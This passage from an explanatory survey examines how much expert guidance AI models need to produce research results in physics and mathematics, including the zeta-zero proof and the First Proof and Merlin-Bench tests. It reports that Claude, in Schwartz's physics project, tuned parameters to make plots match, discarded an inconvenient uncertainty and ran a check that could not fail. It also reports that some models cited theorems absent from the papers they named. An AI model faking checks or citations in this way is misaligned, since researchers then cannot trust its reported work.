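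Spears estimates that six hours of work replaced six person-months, a factor of about 1,000. Six person-months are roughly 1,000 working hours, so the factor is closer to 170. That is still a large speedup, but the six person-months are an estimate, because nobody did the work without the model.

### Supervising Claude like a graduate student

*Vibe physics*, published in March 2026 by Matthew Schwartz of Harvard, gives the most detailed record of errors. Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron–positron collision. The standard approximation breaks down at one point in the C-parameter's distribution, called the Sudakov shoulder, and he wanted a correct prediction there. He chose a problem with established methods, suited to a second-year graduate student, that he was confident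 he could solve himself.

In December 2025 he asked every frontier model for the whole paper in a single prompt, and they all failed badly. He then decided to give Claude only text instructions, without editing any files or pasting in his own calculations, though he allowed himself to pass on work by GPT or Gemini. The three models drafted a plan together, and Claude split it into 102 tasks and kept a written summary of each. Within three days it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft whose equations and plots looked right.

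Schwartz then read the draft carefully and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the actual errors. For a plot with an uncertainty band, it had dropped one source of uncertainty because that source seemed too large, then smoothed the curve. One of its checks could not fail, because Claude multiplied a formula by a correction factor, set the factor to 1, and confirmed that the formula had not changed.

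The worst error was in the factorization formula, on which everything else in the paper depended. The formula splits the prediction into separate factors for the initial collision, the jets of particles and the faint radiation between them. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system, and the result looked so natural that Schwartz didn't notice the error at first. In a two-sentence correction, he told Claude that the part describing the jets was wrong and that it should derive a new one from first principles, which Claude then did. But Schwartz had spent hours confirming that this was the problem, so a log of his prompts would make his contribution look much smaller than it was.

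He also had to say which standard cross-checks to run, because Claude did not identify the ones that were needed. Claude could do each check in about five minutes, while a student might need two weeks. Having GPT and Gemini review Claude's work caught further mistakes, though in a few places all three models missed the same terms. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, presumably because they were trained on much the same literature.

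The paper took two weeks. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him three to five months without AI, and one to two years with a student. In *The final few feet*, Duraisamy (2026) calls Schwartz's report the clearest account of what AI can do for theoretical science, and argues that for now the scientific interaction is what matters. Schwartz concludes that models lack "taste", a sense of which directions will lead somewhere. That may well be true, but his experiment hardly tests it, because he chose both the problem and the general method. The experiment is much better evidence that Opus 4.5 could not be trusted to check its own work.

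### When the expert is wrong

By autumn 2026, some apparent model errors were actually human ones. Suvrat Raju, of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 unpublished physics problems, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that leading models solved about 60% of them in preliminary results that September. When the set was complete, GPT-6 Astra appeared to solve nearly 90%. The team gave it the human solutions to the problems it seemed to have missed and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human solutions, and after rechecking, the team raised its score to 49 out of 50.

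Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin had written one of the faulty solutions. He now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and says it has comments on nearly all of them. He doesn't say how many of the comments are correct. Still, experts make errors too, and in this case the model's error rate was lower.

These were all well-defined calculations. In *TheoPhysEval*, the paper on Raju's test, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) place such calculations late in the research process, after a physicist has constructed a theory, asked the right question of it and turned that question into something calculable. They conclude that research still needs human experts. In the blog post *Microdosing Vibe Physics* (2025), the physicist 4gravitons describes this earlier work as choosing what to leave out. Nobody can consider every possible model or all the evidence, so physicists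 use their experience to guess which simplified calculation will capture what matters.

Models do much worse when they have to make these choices. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) turned 56 of physicists' own projects into benchmark tasks that start with the kind of instruction a lab head might give. Reviewers made sure that the prompts left out anything a competent researcher should know or work out. None of the 26 configurations tested, which covered 22 models, passed more than 46 of 168 attempts (27%). Physicists who read GPT-6 Astra's attempts found that its main weaknesses were insufficient rigour and limited expert intuition, while gaps in knowledge and errors of execution mattered less. The contrast with 98% on Raju's problems somewhat exaggerates the role of intuition, because this benchmark also grades a written paper and fails any attempt that misses even one essential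 requirement.

Physicists disagree about how long people will be needed for the creative parts of research. In *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, Chua (2026) reports that Schwartz and Matthew Ginsberg argued at a March 2026 conference over whether asking good questions will remain human work. By the autumn, Schwartz was predicting that models would take most creative steps themselves by the following summer, according to 果壳's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese article based on Kagan-Kans's interviews. Raju expects the present arrangement, in which AI calculates and people think, to last at least a few months, but doesn't know what will follow. He has stopped admitting doctoral students until he can see what they would face. Karch also worries about training, because he believes students come to understand concepts by working through many routine calculations.

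Meanwhile, the amount of work to check has grown. In October Schwartz counted 20 sessions running on his computer, each with 10 to 20 agents. He could not examine the work of 200 to 400 agents the way he examined Claude's draft. 果壳 also reports that submissions in theoretical high-energy physics rose by about 30% in the first ten months of 2026, after 20 years in which no annual increase exceeded 8%. Schwartz thinks many of the new papers are badly written but their science is probably sound, although nobody has read enough of them to know.

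### Checking without a proof checker

Physicists often check a formula by applying it to a case with a known answer. Lupsasca's black-hole symmetries must turn into the flat-space ones when the mass and spin are set to zero, and they do. But a formula can pass such a test and still be wrong. For instance, an incorrect term proportional to the mass would disappear when the mass is zero. Physicists therefore combine several checks, such as other special cases, numerical simulations and a second derivation, and it takes experience to know which errors each would miss.

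Formal proof matters less to physicists than to mathematicians. In 1954 Yang and Mills wrote down the type of theory that later turned out to describe the strong and weak nuclear forces. 4gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* explains that physicists were content with it, while mathematicians still wanted a proof that it made sense. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the pure version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Karch commented that no physicist cared. Experiments had long since convinced them that the theory works, which a proof could not have done.

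The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that AI mastered mathematics and programming first because both have self-contained ways to check an answer, which training depends on. Physicists he knows put their field 6 to 12 months behind. Daniel Harlow of MIT sees a deeper difference, and 果壳 quotes him as saying that nobody can provide a machine-checked certificate that a given theory is the theory of quantum gravity. Schwartz considers the obstacle temporary. But observing quantum effects of gravity directly would take a collider about a million billion times more powerful than the largest one in existence. On 25 November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford posted a new proposal for quantum gravity, with several calculations and proofs he had worked out over months of exchanges with GPT-6 Astra. Other physicists can check the mathematics, but for now they can't test whether the proposal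 describes the universe.

*Physics Is Different* (Smidt, 2026) emphasizes that standards of evidence vary widely even within physics. In biology, researchers usually check a claim by running another experiment. GPT-5 Pro suggested seven groups of follow-up experiments to Unutmaz within minutes, but in the original protocol the cells had to grow for two weeks before anyone could measure the result, so he still had to decide which experiments to do first.

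## Results obtained with little human direction

Jarred Sumner works at Anthropic and is not a mathematician. In late July 2026 he asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, and he left the mathematical decisions to the model. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but by early August it had improved a related result, raising the share of the zeta function's non-trivial zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The previous fifty years of work had raised that share from a third to 41.6%. If a model can do this for someone who couldn't have suggested a method, expert guidance may matter less than the accounts of Alpöge, Wang or Schwartz imply.

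### Six hundred failures and sixty agents

Claude wrote *More than two thirds of the zeta zeros are simple* (Alpöge and Furman, 2026), and two Anthropic mathematicians verified it. An appendix describes the search and quotes some of the prompts. In the first session, Claude generated about 650 ideas and subjected each to hostile review. 106 survived as consistent fragments, but none was even a partial proof. Sumner opened the second session by telling Claude to resume and to "take a big leap of faith in your capabilities". Claude declined. Every surviving fragment restated a known theorem, was equivalent to the hypothesis, was a numerical check that proved nothing, or was close to a tautology, and Claude replied that believing harder would not fix that. Sumner pressed again ("you need to believe in yourself"), and Claude agreed to work at full strength as long as it could report honestly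 whatever survived.

It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, each with its own approach. Each subagent was told to write out its actual reasoning, name the first step it could not fully justify, and test its idea on functions that resemble the zeta function but are known to violate their own version of the hypothesis. An argument that also "proves" the hypothesis for one of those functions must contain a mistake, so the subagents could discard most bad ideas with little work.

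The idea that worked came from a subagent with a different goal. Mathematicians can encode a stretch of zeros in a matrix, a square table of numbers. Every matrix of this kind has characteristic values, called eigenvalues, which may be positive or negative. The subagent's job was to find a limit on the number of negative eigenvalues. After three and a half hours, it had found that this limit would be useless but that counting the positive eigenvalues was useful.

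In a stretch with 100 zeros, ignoring small errors, the eigenvalues add up to 100 and their squares add up to about 133. The primes determine both totals without any assumption about where the zeros are. A standard inequality then implies that at least 100²/133 ≈ 75 of the eigenvalues are positive. Each zero on the line contributes at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair also contributes at most one. With 25 pairs, the other 50 zeros are on the line, so there are at most 50 + 25 = 75 positive eigenvalues. More pairs would lower this maximum below 75, so there are at most 25 pairs, and at least 50 of the 100 zeros are on the line.

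Claude first thought the argument was probably wrong. It sent the argument to three reviewers who could not see each other's work, each looking for a particular flaw, and all three cleared it. When asked whether the proportion could go higher, Claude identified two options. The next morning a fresh subagent pursued the better one and found a sharper inequality, which guarantees 4 × 100 − 2 × 100 − 133 ≈ 67 zeros on the line. A choice of test function from the 1970s accounts for the last half of a percentage point. After ten rounds of review, Claude concluded that checking its own work again would not help and asked for a human number theorist.

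By the appendix's rough count, two of the 60 subagents supplied the key steps, 13 contributed supporting ideas, 13 acted as reviewers, two drafted the paper and 30 made no progress.

### What the encouragement may have done

According to Anthropic, Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself", and they seem to have helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism. Alpöge and Furman write that encouragement "licensed breadth", meaning that Claude launched a wide search it had been reluctant to start, but that it was no substitute for verification. This is plausible, because if a model has learned from its training data how hard the Riemann hypothesis is, it has little reason to write 31 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) about it. An encouraging message can change that even if it contains no mathematics.

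Still, this was one project, and the second session also differed from the first in that it began with the record of the earlier failures on disk and explored the problem in much more depth. Nobody knows what a plain "continue" would have done. In Wang's work on AdaBoost, models kept declining the problem because it was open, and urging them on within the same conversation did not help. The difference may be that Wang's solver was still pursuing its failing approach, while Sumner's push led to dozens of new ones.

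If encouragement does work this way, it is guidance that any user or a short script can supply. Either can also ask whether a result can be improved, which requires no knowledge of number theory. The answer to that question raised the proportion from a half to two thirds. The paper's acknowledgments generously call Sumner its human co-author "in every meaningful sense", but they credit his questions and his insistence on a genuine attempt as well as his encouragement.

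### What specialists did afterwards

Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman independently checked the argument and condensed it. They also corrected the credit for one of its main ingredients, which a subagent had attributed to the wrong paper. Brian Conrey and Daniel Goldston, two leading experts on these zeros, commented on the manuscript, and another employee directed the translation into Lean. This work made the result easier to trust and to read, but the last mathematical improvement came from copies of Claude acting as referees. They noticed that the same inequality shows that two thirds of the zeros are both on the line and simple (of multiplicity one).

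James Maynard of Oxford told Howlett that the problem had needed a new idea and that Claude's proof seemed to provide one. He saw no path from it to the full hypothesis. Even a proof for 100% of the zeros would allow rare exceptions.

Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* reports that Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine then confirmed the result by a more intuitive route. He compared Claude to big machines that pull a treasure out of an archaeological site, where people would dig carefully to learn how it came to be buried there. His paper *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (2026) replaces the whole matrix construction with a single inequality. This gave him two bounds that Claude had not found, including that at least 88.76% of the zeros are simple, on the line, or both. Others quickly built on his version. *Proportions of the non-trivial zeros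 of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) refines his inequality, and *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) raises the share of zeros that are simple and on the line to 67.35%. Alpöge and Claude's November proof overtook these figures. An older theorem that had assumed the hypothesis now shows that at least 70.3% of the zeros are simple.

### Unpublished problems and old ones

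A single success could be a lucky exception, but First Proof also records failures because the mathematicians who run it set a fixed list of ten problems with unpublished solutions. In the first round, in February 2026, anyone could take part and nobody verified how much human help the systems had received. *Bolzano* (Balko, Grebík and colleagues, 2026) states that Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved six of the ten problems and that OpenAI reported at least five likely correct solutions. The two scores aren't fully comparable because OpenAI used some human guidance. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the researcher's role with Aletheia is to pose the problem in ordinary language.

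The organizers ran all later tests themselves. Each system had 24 hours to solve the ten problems without human input, and about 30 experts graded the anonymized answers. In the third round, in October, First Proof (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven problems and that ProofCouncil, an academic team's system built around Astra and other models, solved nine. Every problem was solved by at least one system. These results suggest that the best systems now usually need no human help beyond the question itself when the question is well posed and has a proof of at most 12 pages.

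Most research questions do not fit that description. Each contributor already knew that their question had an answer that fits in a few pages. There is no such assurance for the problems in the Erdős database, which may be one reason why Aletheia did so much worse on them. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that AI tools helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved between October 2025 and February 2026, mostly by finding forgotten papers that contained solutions. In at least two cases, a model had constructed an original proof with little human input. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the first recognized autonomous solution with no known predecessor. An AI system called Aristotle wrote that proof directly in Lean, and a person then turned it into readable mathematics with a lot of help from ChatGPT.

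Problem 1196 is a stronger argument against expert guidance. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics and had not yet been to university, got ChatGPT to solve it in April 2026. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that earlier attempts began by rephrasing the problem in terms of probability. ChatGPT kept the original wording and found a route that surprised specialists. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford compared it to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of aesthetics and convention. An expert guiding the conversation would plausibly have given ChatGPT the bad hint of starting with probability.

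### OpenAI's results by the hundred

At the start of August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all from an internal version of Astra. According to its statement, which thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalized them. OpenAI had described a similar division of labour for an earlier result with GPT-5.2, in which people concentrated on verification and clear writing and did not supply "mathematical scaffolding", although it added that expert judgment remained essential. A 166-page proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, followed in September. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) counts it among the year's breakthroughs.

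The largest release followed on 6 October, with 722 manuscripts covering 372 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines what OpenAI disclosed about them. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a result for roughly one in eleven. Of these results, 63% are claimed as full solutions and another 27% as special cases. An average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

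OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so for the other 362 the evidence that people contributed little is almost entirely OpenAI's own statement. The claim is believable because hardly any organization could provide close expert guidance on 4,000 problems. But this argument is weakest for the most impressive results. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard procedure did not produce the theorem that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Someone decided to treat that problem differently, and the published description omits what they did.

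### Computation in place of a hint

A hint about strategy makes each attempt more likely to succeed, but running more attempts also raises the chance that at least one will. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 60 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. A hint that raised the chance per attempt from 5% to 50% would make one attempt about as likely to produce a solution as 14 attempts without the hint. When computing is cheap and someone can recognize the correct answer, such a hint saves money but isn't needed to find the solution.

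In First Proof's third round, Astra alone answered seven problems correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, which calls its models many times and checks their work, answered nine correctly for $1,888, about 50 times as much. No person gave either system a hint, so the two additional correct answers came from more computation and a better way of organizing it.

The calculation fails when attempts share a mistake. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model has a misconception that spoils every attempt, and that otherwise each attempt succeeds half the time. A single attempt still has a 5% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 60 attempts succeeds is only about 10%. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks like a shared mistake. Two systems that ran on GPT-5.5 Pro based their failed proofs for a probability problem on the same two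 lemmas, and both cited papers that do not contain those lemmas. ProofCouncil, which at the time also ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, took another approach and passed, so rerunning a model in a different setup can sometimes avoid a shared mistake.

Sumner's first session supports the same conclusion. All 650 ideas failed to prove the hypothesis, but if each had independently had even a 0.5% chance, there would have been a 96% chance of at least one success. Either the chances were far smaller or the ideas failed for common reasons. In the second session, Claude deliberately gave its subagents distant starting points. The subagent that reached two thirds started from the work of the one that had reached a half, a step that 60 independent attempts at the problem would have missed.

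A checker that accepts some wrong proofs causes a different failure. Suppose 60 attempts produce three correct proofs and 57 wrong ones, and the checker accepts all the correct ones and a tenth of the wrong ones. The user ends up with about nine accepted proofs, six of them wrong, and running more attempts does not change that proportion. On a harder problem, where each attempt has a 0.5% chance of being correct, only about one accepted proof in 20 would be correct.

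Lean catches errors in a proof if someone has formalized the right statement. Otherwise, errors can be hard to catch. On a geometry problem in First Proof's second round, GPT-5.5 Pro cited a theorem from an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. The theorem isn't in that paper, and it was essentially the statement the model had to prove. The paper's author would notice this at once, but a checker that never opened the paper might not. Price and his collaborator Kevin Barreto routinely have ChatGPT look for errors in its own proofs until it finds none, but Castelvecchi warns that models miss many errors and report others that don't exist. Barreto also obtained a Lean proof for problem 1196.

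Even a checking system may need human help. Aletheia produced two answers to one First Proof problem, one valid and one with a well-hidden fatal error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a test of whether the researchers' own checking agent could find the error. Before the test, the researchers cut the faulty answer down to the relevant part and spelled out a convention that specialists take for granted. Systems can also decline to answer. The third round of First Proof penalized wrong answers, and Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and solved three, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

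### The human input that remains

In early 2026, people still contributed a lot, even to results they classed as autonomous. Balko and colleagues built Bolzano in Prague. It runs several prover agents in parallel, has a verifier check and combine their work, and lets the user add instructions between rounds. They describe eight results and grade each on Feng and colleagues' three-level autonomy scale.

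| Problem | What people supplied besides checking | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Finding collisions in a function's outputs | The question and, after a flawed proof, a different strategy | Collaboration |
| Security of a cryptographic protocol | A simplified protocol and a proof of an easier case | Collaboration |
| Size of approximate equilibria in games | The question and the direction of the proof | Autonomous |
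| Tilings of the plane | The question, from a project in progress | Autonomous |
| Search trees with interleaved requests | The question | Autonomous |
| Opinions spreading in a network | The question, with an error that Bolzano corrected | Autonomous |
| Splitting a set under constraints | A conjecture, which Bolzano disproved and repaired | Autonomous |
| Two definitions of an efficient heap | A theorem that a researcher had already proved | Primarily human |

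The grade in the third row is hard to justify. A researcher pointed out the right direction, and Bolzano settled the main question in the first of four rounds, yet the result counts as autonomous. The direction in the first row was also short: the researcher told Bolzano to "discard the case analysis strategy" and gave it another. That result counts as a collaboration. The last row has the opposite problem, because a person had proved the theorem first, but Bolzano found its own proof and a stronger statement. Balko and colleagues admit that human and AI contributions are hard to separate, and they did not compare Bolzano with an ordinary chat. Their evidence indicates that guidance still mattered in early 2026 for choosing problems, high-level strategy and verification. First Proof's October results suggest that guidance on strategy has since become less necessary, at least for problems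 of that size.

Much of the human contribution to the zeta-function result was already in the literature. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery showed that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Farzad Aryan, and then a group that included Goldston, showed that Montgomery's central formula holds without that assumption. Goldston and Ade Irma Suriajaya had identified the one remaining obstacle in print and asked what would follow if someone removed it. A model that can read 54 papers during a search can get strategy hints from published questions like theirs, without the user supplying any. Such hints don't fully explain the result, because the subagent that got around the obstacle was working on something else at the time.

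People also designed the systems. Sumner could rely on encouragement because Anthropic had already built the software that lets Claude work as an agent. In an ordinary chat, "keep going" would have led to one more attempt instead of a coordinated search.

Finally, people choose which results to publish. First Proof reports every problem it poses, and OpenAI's October release at least gave an approximate total. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success when it published the ten results in August. Anthropic's announcement describes one unreasonable challenge from one staff member and gives no count of any others.

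## Tests that vary the guidance and keep the problem fixed

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration*, tested models with and without hints on problems from their own statistics research, most without a published proof. They used GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and found much the same pattern in all three. They arranged the cases in four pairs, each with one where the models were useful and one where they weren't. They count eight problems, but one appears on both sides of its pair, so only seven are distinct.

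### Short hints for statistical proofs

One of the four successes needed no hint about method. The task was to calculate how much an estimate of heritability, the share of a trait's variation that comes from genes, would vary between samples. The prompt still contained a warning, partly in capitals, not to treat the genetic effects as random. Sun and colleagues needed the warning because the model had assumed random effects, as is usual in the literature, even when the prompt specified fixed ones. This counts as zero-shot prompting, but someone first had to see the model fail and rewrite the prompt.

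In the other three successes, the model needed a few sentences of help beyond the problem statement, and the help took a different form each time. One problem was to find an upper limit on the prediction error of a method that borrows data from a second site. The model's first limit was valid but too loose to show much about what the error depends on. When given the names of two papers with suitable techniques, but no explanation of them, the model found a much tighter limit.

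Another problem concerned the random noise that organizations can add to published statistics to protect individuals' privacy. There are several ways to measure how much protection the noise gives, and the question was whether these measures contain the same information. The model overlooked that the noise was symmetric, so it answered a more general question and got a different result. A one-sentence reminder to consider the symmetry and rethink the conclusion fixed this. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the model wasn't missing a strategy. The reminder also revealed that the first answer was wrong, and only someone who knew or strongly suspected the right answer could have told the model that.

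### The copula problem, with and without the hint

The remaining success is the clearest example of a strategy hint. It concerns extreme events that may happen together, such as very bad days for two shares. The copula C(a, b) is the chance that a day is among the worst fraction a of days for the first share and the worst fraction b for the second. Both shares have one of their worst 1% of days on the same day once in 10,000 days if they are independent, and once in 100 days if they always move together. In general, C(u, u) is u² for independent shares and u for shares that always move together. The exponent, 2 or 1 here, measures how closely the extremes are linked, and it equals the limit of log C(u, u) / log u as u approaches zero.

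Sun and colleagues wanted to prove that this exponent stays the same if one multiplies the first threshold by a fixed number γ and divides the second by it. With γ = 2, for example, the thresholds become 2u and u/2. (Their full definition also lets the two thresholds shrink at different rates.)

In the first prompt, they described the research project, stated the claim and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to "give a full formal proof for the problem". The model returned a long, well-organized derivation with no obvious calculation errors. They rejected it because it used a technique rare for this kind of problem and didn't state the conditions its steps depended on.

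Sun and colleagues then added a hint telling the model to compare the expression for two values of γ and show that the difference falls below any chosen ε once u is small enough. They told it to "use the triangle inequality by adding and subtracting terms inside the absolute value" and to state what kind of convergence it was assuming. By the triangle inequality, the distance from one value to another is at most the sum of the distances between stops along the way. GPT-5.4 Thinking split the difference into three parts, kept each below ε/3 and listed its conditions. Sun and colleagues accepted this proof as correct and complete. Their hint both recommended a method and asked for the conditions missing from the first attempt, and they didn't test the two parts separately.

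Sun and colleagues also tested a vaguer hint. In a new prompt, they replaced the method with four keywords, including "extreme value theory", and asked the model to choose a strategy before carrying it out. The model proposed to bound the quantity between two others with the same exponent. Sun and colleagues judged this strategy wrong because they believe a correct proof requires the triangle inequality and a strong form of convergence.

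However, the model's strategy works. Raising either threshold never lowers C, so C(2u, u/2) lies between C(u/2, u/2) and C(2u, 2u), which are C(u, u) with u halved and doubled. Halving or doubling u changes log u by only about 0.7, which becomes negligible as log u goes to minus infinity. Both bounds therefore have the same exponent as C(u, u), and so does C(2u, u/2). With other factors in place of 2 and 1/2, the argument covers every γ and also thresholds that shrink at different rates. It assumes only that the exponent exists for one value of γ.

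The model may still have written the proof badly, since Sun and colleagues report unverified assumptions and gaps in it. But then it chose a good strategy and failed to carry it out, and they use the example to show the opposite. Specialists who know the standard method can easily mark a different one as a mistake. This is a risk whenever the same people write the hints and grade the answers.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

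The execution–strategy gap is Sun and colleagues' name for their main finding, that models carry out a suitable strategy more reliably than they find one. A simple formula makes the idea easier to test. Let s be the chance that the model chooses a workable strategy, and e the chance that it then carries the strategy out correctly:

chance of success = s × e

There is a gap if e is larger than s. With s = 0.2 and e = 0.8, the model succeeds 16% of the time. A hint that always supplies a workable strategy raises s to 1 and the success rate to 80%. Better hints about strategy can't raise it further, because the remaining failures are in execution.

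Long proofs lower e. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a five-step proof 77% of the time and a twenty-step proof only 36% of the time. This fits the cases where hints didn't help. After the variance calculation, Sun and colleagues asked for a full theorem showing that the error of the heritability estimate follows a bell curve in large samples. All three models failed, even though they were pointed to one paper for the variance and another for the bell curve. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced little more than a sketch, GPT-5.4 Thinking assumed a variance that it should have derived, and Claude Opus 4.6 proved the result for a modified target. Something similar happened when Sun and colleagues extended the data-borrowing problem to many sites and named three papers. The model gave the errors from the early stages a name, assumed that they stabilized,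 and left them unspecified in the final answer.

The fourth failure was an open-ended question about privacy. Sun and colleagues tried it only without a hint, so the result doesn't show whether a hint would have helped.

They recommend breaking long proofs into smaller problems. The heritability pair gives this some support, since a model could do a simplified version of the variance step by itself. But they don't report going back to a failed proof and completing it piece by piece.

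They also acknowledge that the printed prompts simplify what happened, and that a guided result typically took more exploration than the paper shows. They don't give the number of attempts, so some of the improvement may have come from trying more often, which can produce a success even when the hint adds nothing.

### Four levels of advice on forty tasks

In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of human grading by building Merlin-Bench, a set of 100 tasks graded by a program called the verifier. The model has to convince the verifier that something is true by following a fixed protocol, usually within ten minutes.

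For example, the model may have to show that no relabelling of the points turns one network into another. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels and shows the result to the model, which must identify the original. A model that can tell the networks apart will always be right. If the networks were the same apart from their labels, the model could only guess, so the verifier repeats the test until the chance of guessing correctly every time is at most about one in eight million.

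To measure the effect of advice, Shu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra the 40 tasks that involve several rounds of this kind. They ran each task with no advice and with three types of prompt:

- The Engineer prompt contains no mathematics. It gives a timetable for the ten minutes and tells the model to save every message from the verifier and to check the format of its own messages before sending them.
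- The Student prompt describes a general method for the type of problem. For the networks, this means finding a property that relabelling can't change, and the prompt lists several candidates.
- The Expert prompt consists of the Student prompt plus a short note on how this particular task was constructed and how to take advantage of that.

One of the network tasks uses prisms, which are two rings of points joined by rungs, and Möbius ladders, which are the same but with a twist. If the number of rungs is even, one can colour the prism's points with two colours so that every line joins different colours, but this is impossible for the Möbius ladder. Relabelling the points doesn't change whether such a colouring exists, so testing for one identifies the network. The Expert prompt points to the construction and recommends this test. The Student prompt only lists this property among several to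 compare.

Terra passed 9 of the 40 tasks without advice, 14 with the Engineer prompt, 9 with the Student prompt and 22 with the Expert prompt. The Expert prompt raised the success rate by 32.5 percentage points. Treating the two sets of 40 results as independent samples gives a margin of error of about 20 points, so the true gain could be from about 12 to 53 points. Halving that margin would take about four times as many tasks.

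The Engineer prompt's gain of 12.5 points has a similar margin and could be chance, but it is a little more credible. Over three runs without advice, Terra averaged 9.3 tasks with a standard deviation of only 0.6, so it would be surprising if it passed 14 of the same tasks through luck alone. The number of runs with mistakes in handling the protocol and tools also fell from 18 to 15.

A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, did about as well without any advice, averaging 21 of the 40 tasks over three runs. On this benchmark, then, an expert's strategy helped about as much as switching to the better model. Shu and colleagues didn't give Sol the Expert prompt, so it is unclear how much better it could have done with it.

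They also classified many of the runs by whether the model had a broadly correct method, which allows a rough estimate of s and e.

| Model and advice | Broadly correct method | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Terra, no advice | 16 of 40 | 9 |
| Terra, Engineer | not given | 14 |
| Terra, Student | 22 of 40 | 9 |
| Terra, Expert | not given | 22 |
| Sol, no advice (one run) | 32 of 40 | 24 |

Without advice, Terra found a broadly correct method on 16 tasks and passed 9 of those, so s is about 0.40 and e about 0.56. If the Expert prompt always supplied a workable strategy and changed nothing else, the Expert results give a second estimate, with e at 22/40, or 0.55, and s at 9/22, or 0.41. The two estimates agree more closely than one could expect from such small numbers. They suggest that Terra has an execution–strategy gap, but that execution is also a serious weakness, since Terra failed nearly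 half the tasks where it had a broadly correct method.

The Student prompt fits the formula less well. With it, Terra had a broadly correct method on six more tasks but didn't pass any more tasks. The tasks where Terra needed help finding the method were probably also the hardest for it to carry out. The Expert prompt may have worked partly by making execution easier, because it specified which structure to look for. So 32.5 points probably overstates how much choosing the strategy contributed by itself.

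Tools made an even larger difference. When Shu and colleagues removed the models' ability to run code on a separate set of 18 easier tasks, Terra's score fell from 10 to 2 and Sol's from 12 to 2.

### How good a hint has to be

The people who wrote the hints in these tests already knew what would help. Shu and colleagues created each task around a hidden structure that makes it solvable, and the Expert prompt reveals it. Sun and colleagues knew a standard method for the copula problem, and Lupsasca had already found the black-hole symmetries when he chose his warm-up. A researcher working on an open problem has to rely on intuition, which can be wrong, and none of these tests measured the effect of a bad hint.

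Suppose the model always follows the hint, and the researcher suggests a workable strategy with probability h. The formula then gives a success rate of h × e with the hint, compared with s × e without it. The hint therefore helps only if the researcher chooses workable strategies more often than the model does (h greater than s), and it hurts if the researcher chooses them less often. On the Merlin-Bench tasks, h would have to exceed about 40% for Terra and, judging from the one run in the table, 80% for Sol. If the suggested strategy were always workable, the hint would multiply Terra's success rate by 2.5 and Sol's by only 1.25.

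On open research problems, both models would choose a workable strategy much less often, so the thresholds would be lower and a good hint would help more. But as models get better at choosing, a researcher's intuition also has to get better to be worth following. Erdős problem 1196 may already be an example, since ChatGPT solved it by avoiding the step specialists usually started with.

A researcher who isn't sure of a hint can run some attempts with it and some without. This takes extra computing but limits the damage from a bad hint. It also means the researcher doesn't have to choose between giving the model a strategy and letting it choose its own.

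### Advice from another model

Strategic advice can come from a model instead of a person. *ALBILICH* (Gong, Zeng and Yang, 2026) describes a system in which copies of GPT-5.6-Sol play different roles. Some look for proofs, others look for counterexamples or check individual steps, and one acts as a "PhD advisor". The advisor steps in when the work stalls, for instance when a checker keeps rejecting the same step or several approaches run into the same gap. It can suggest an easier sub-problem or pause an approach, but it can't declare anything proved.

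Gong and colleagues tested the advisor on problem 21.142 from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. The problem fixes two different primes p and q, and asks whether every finite group fits inside a larger finite group generated by two elements, of orders p and q. The two elements must still generate the larger group after each is replaced by any of its conjugates, which are elements that play the same role elsewhere in the group. The answer turned out to be no.

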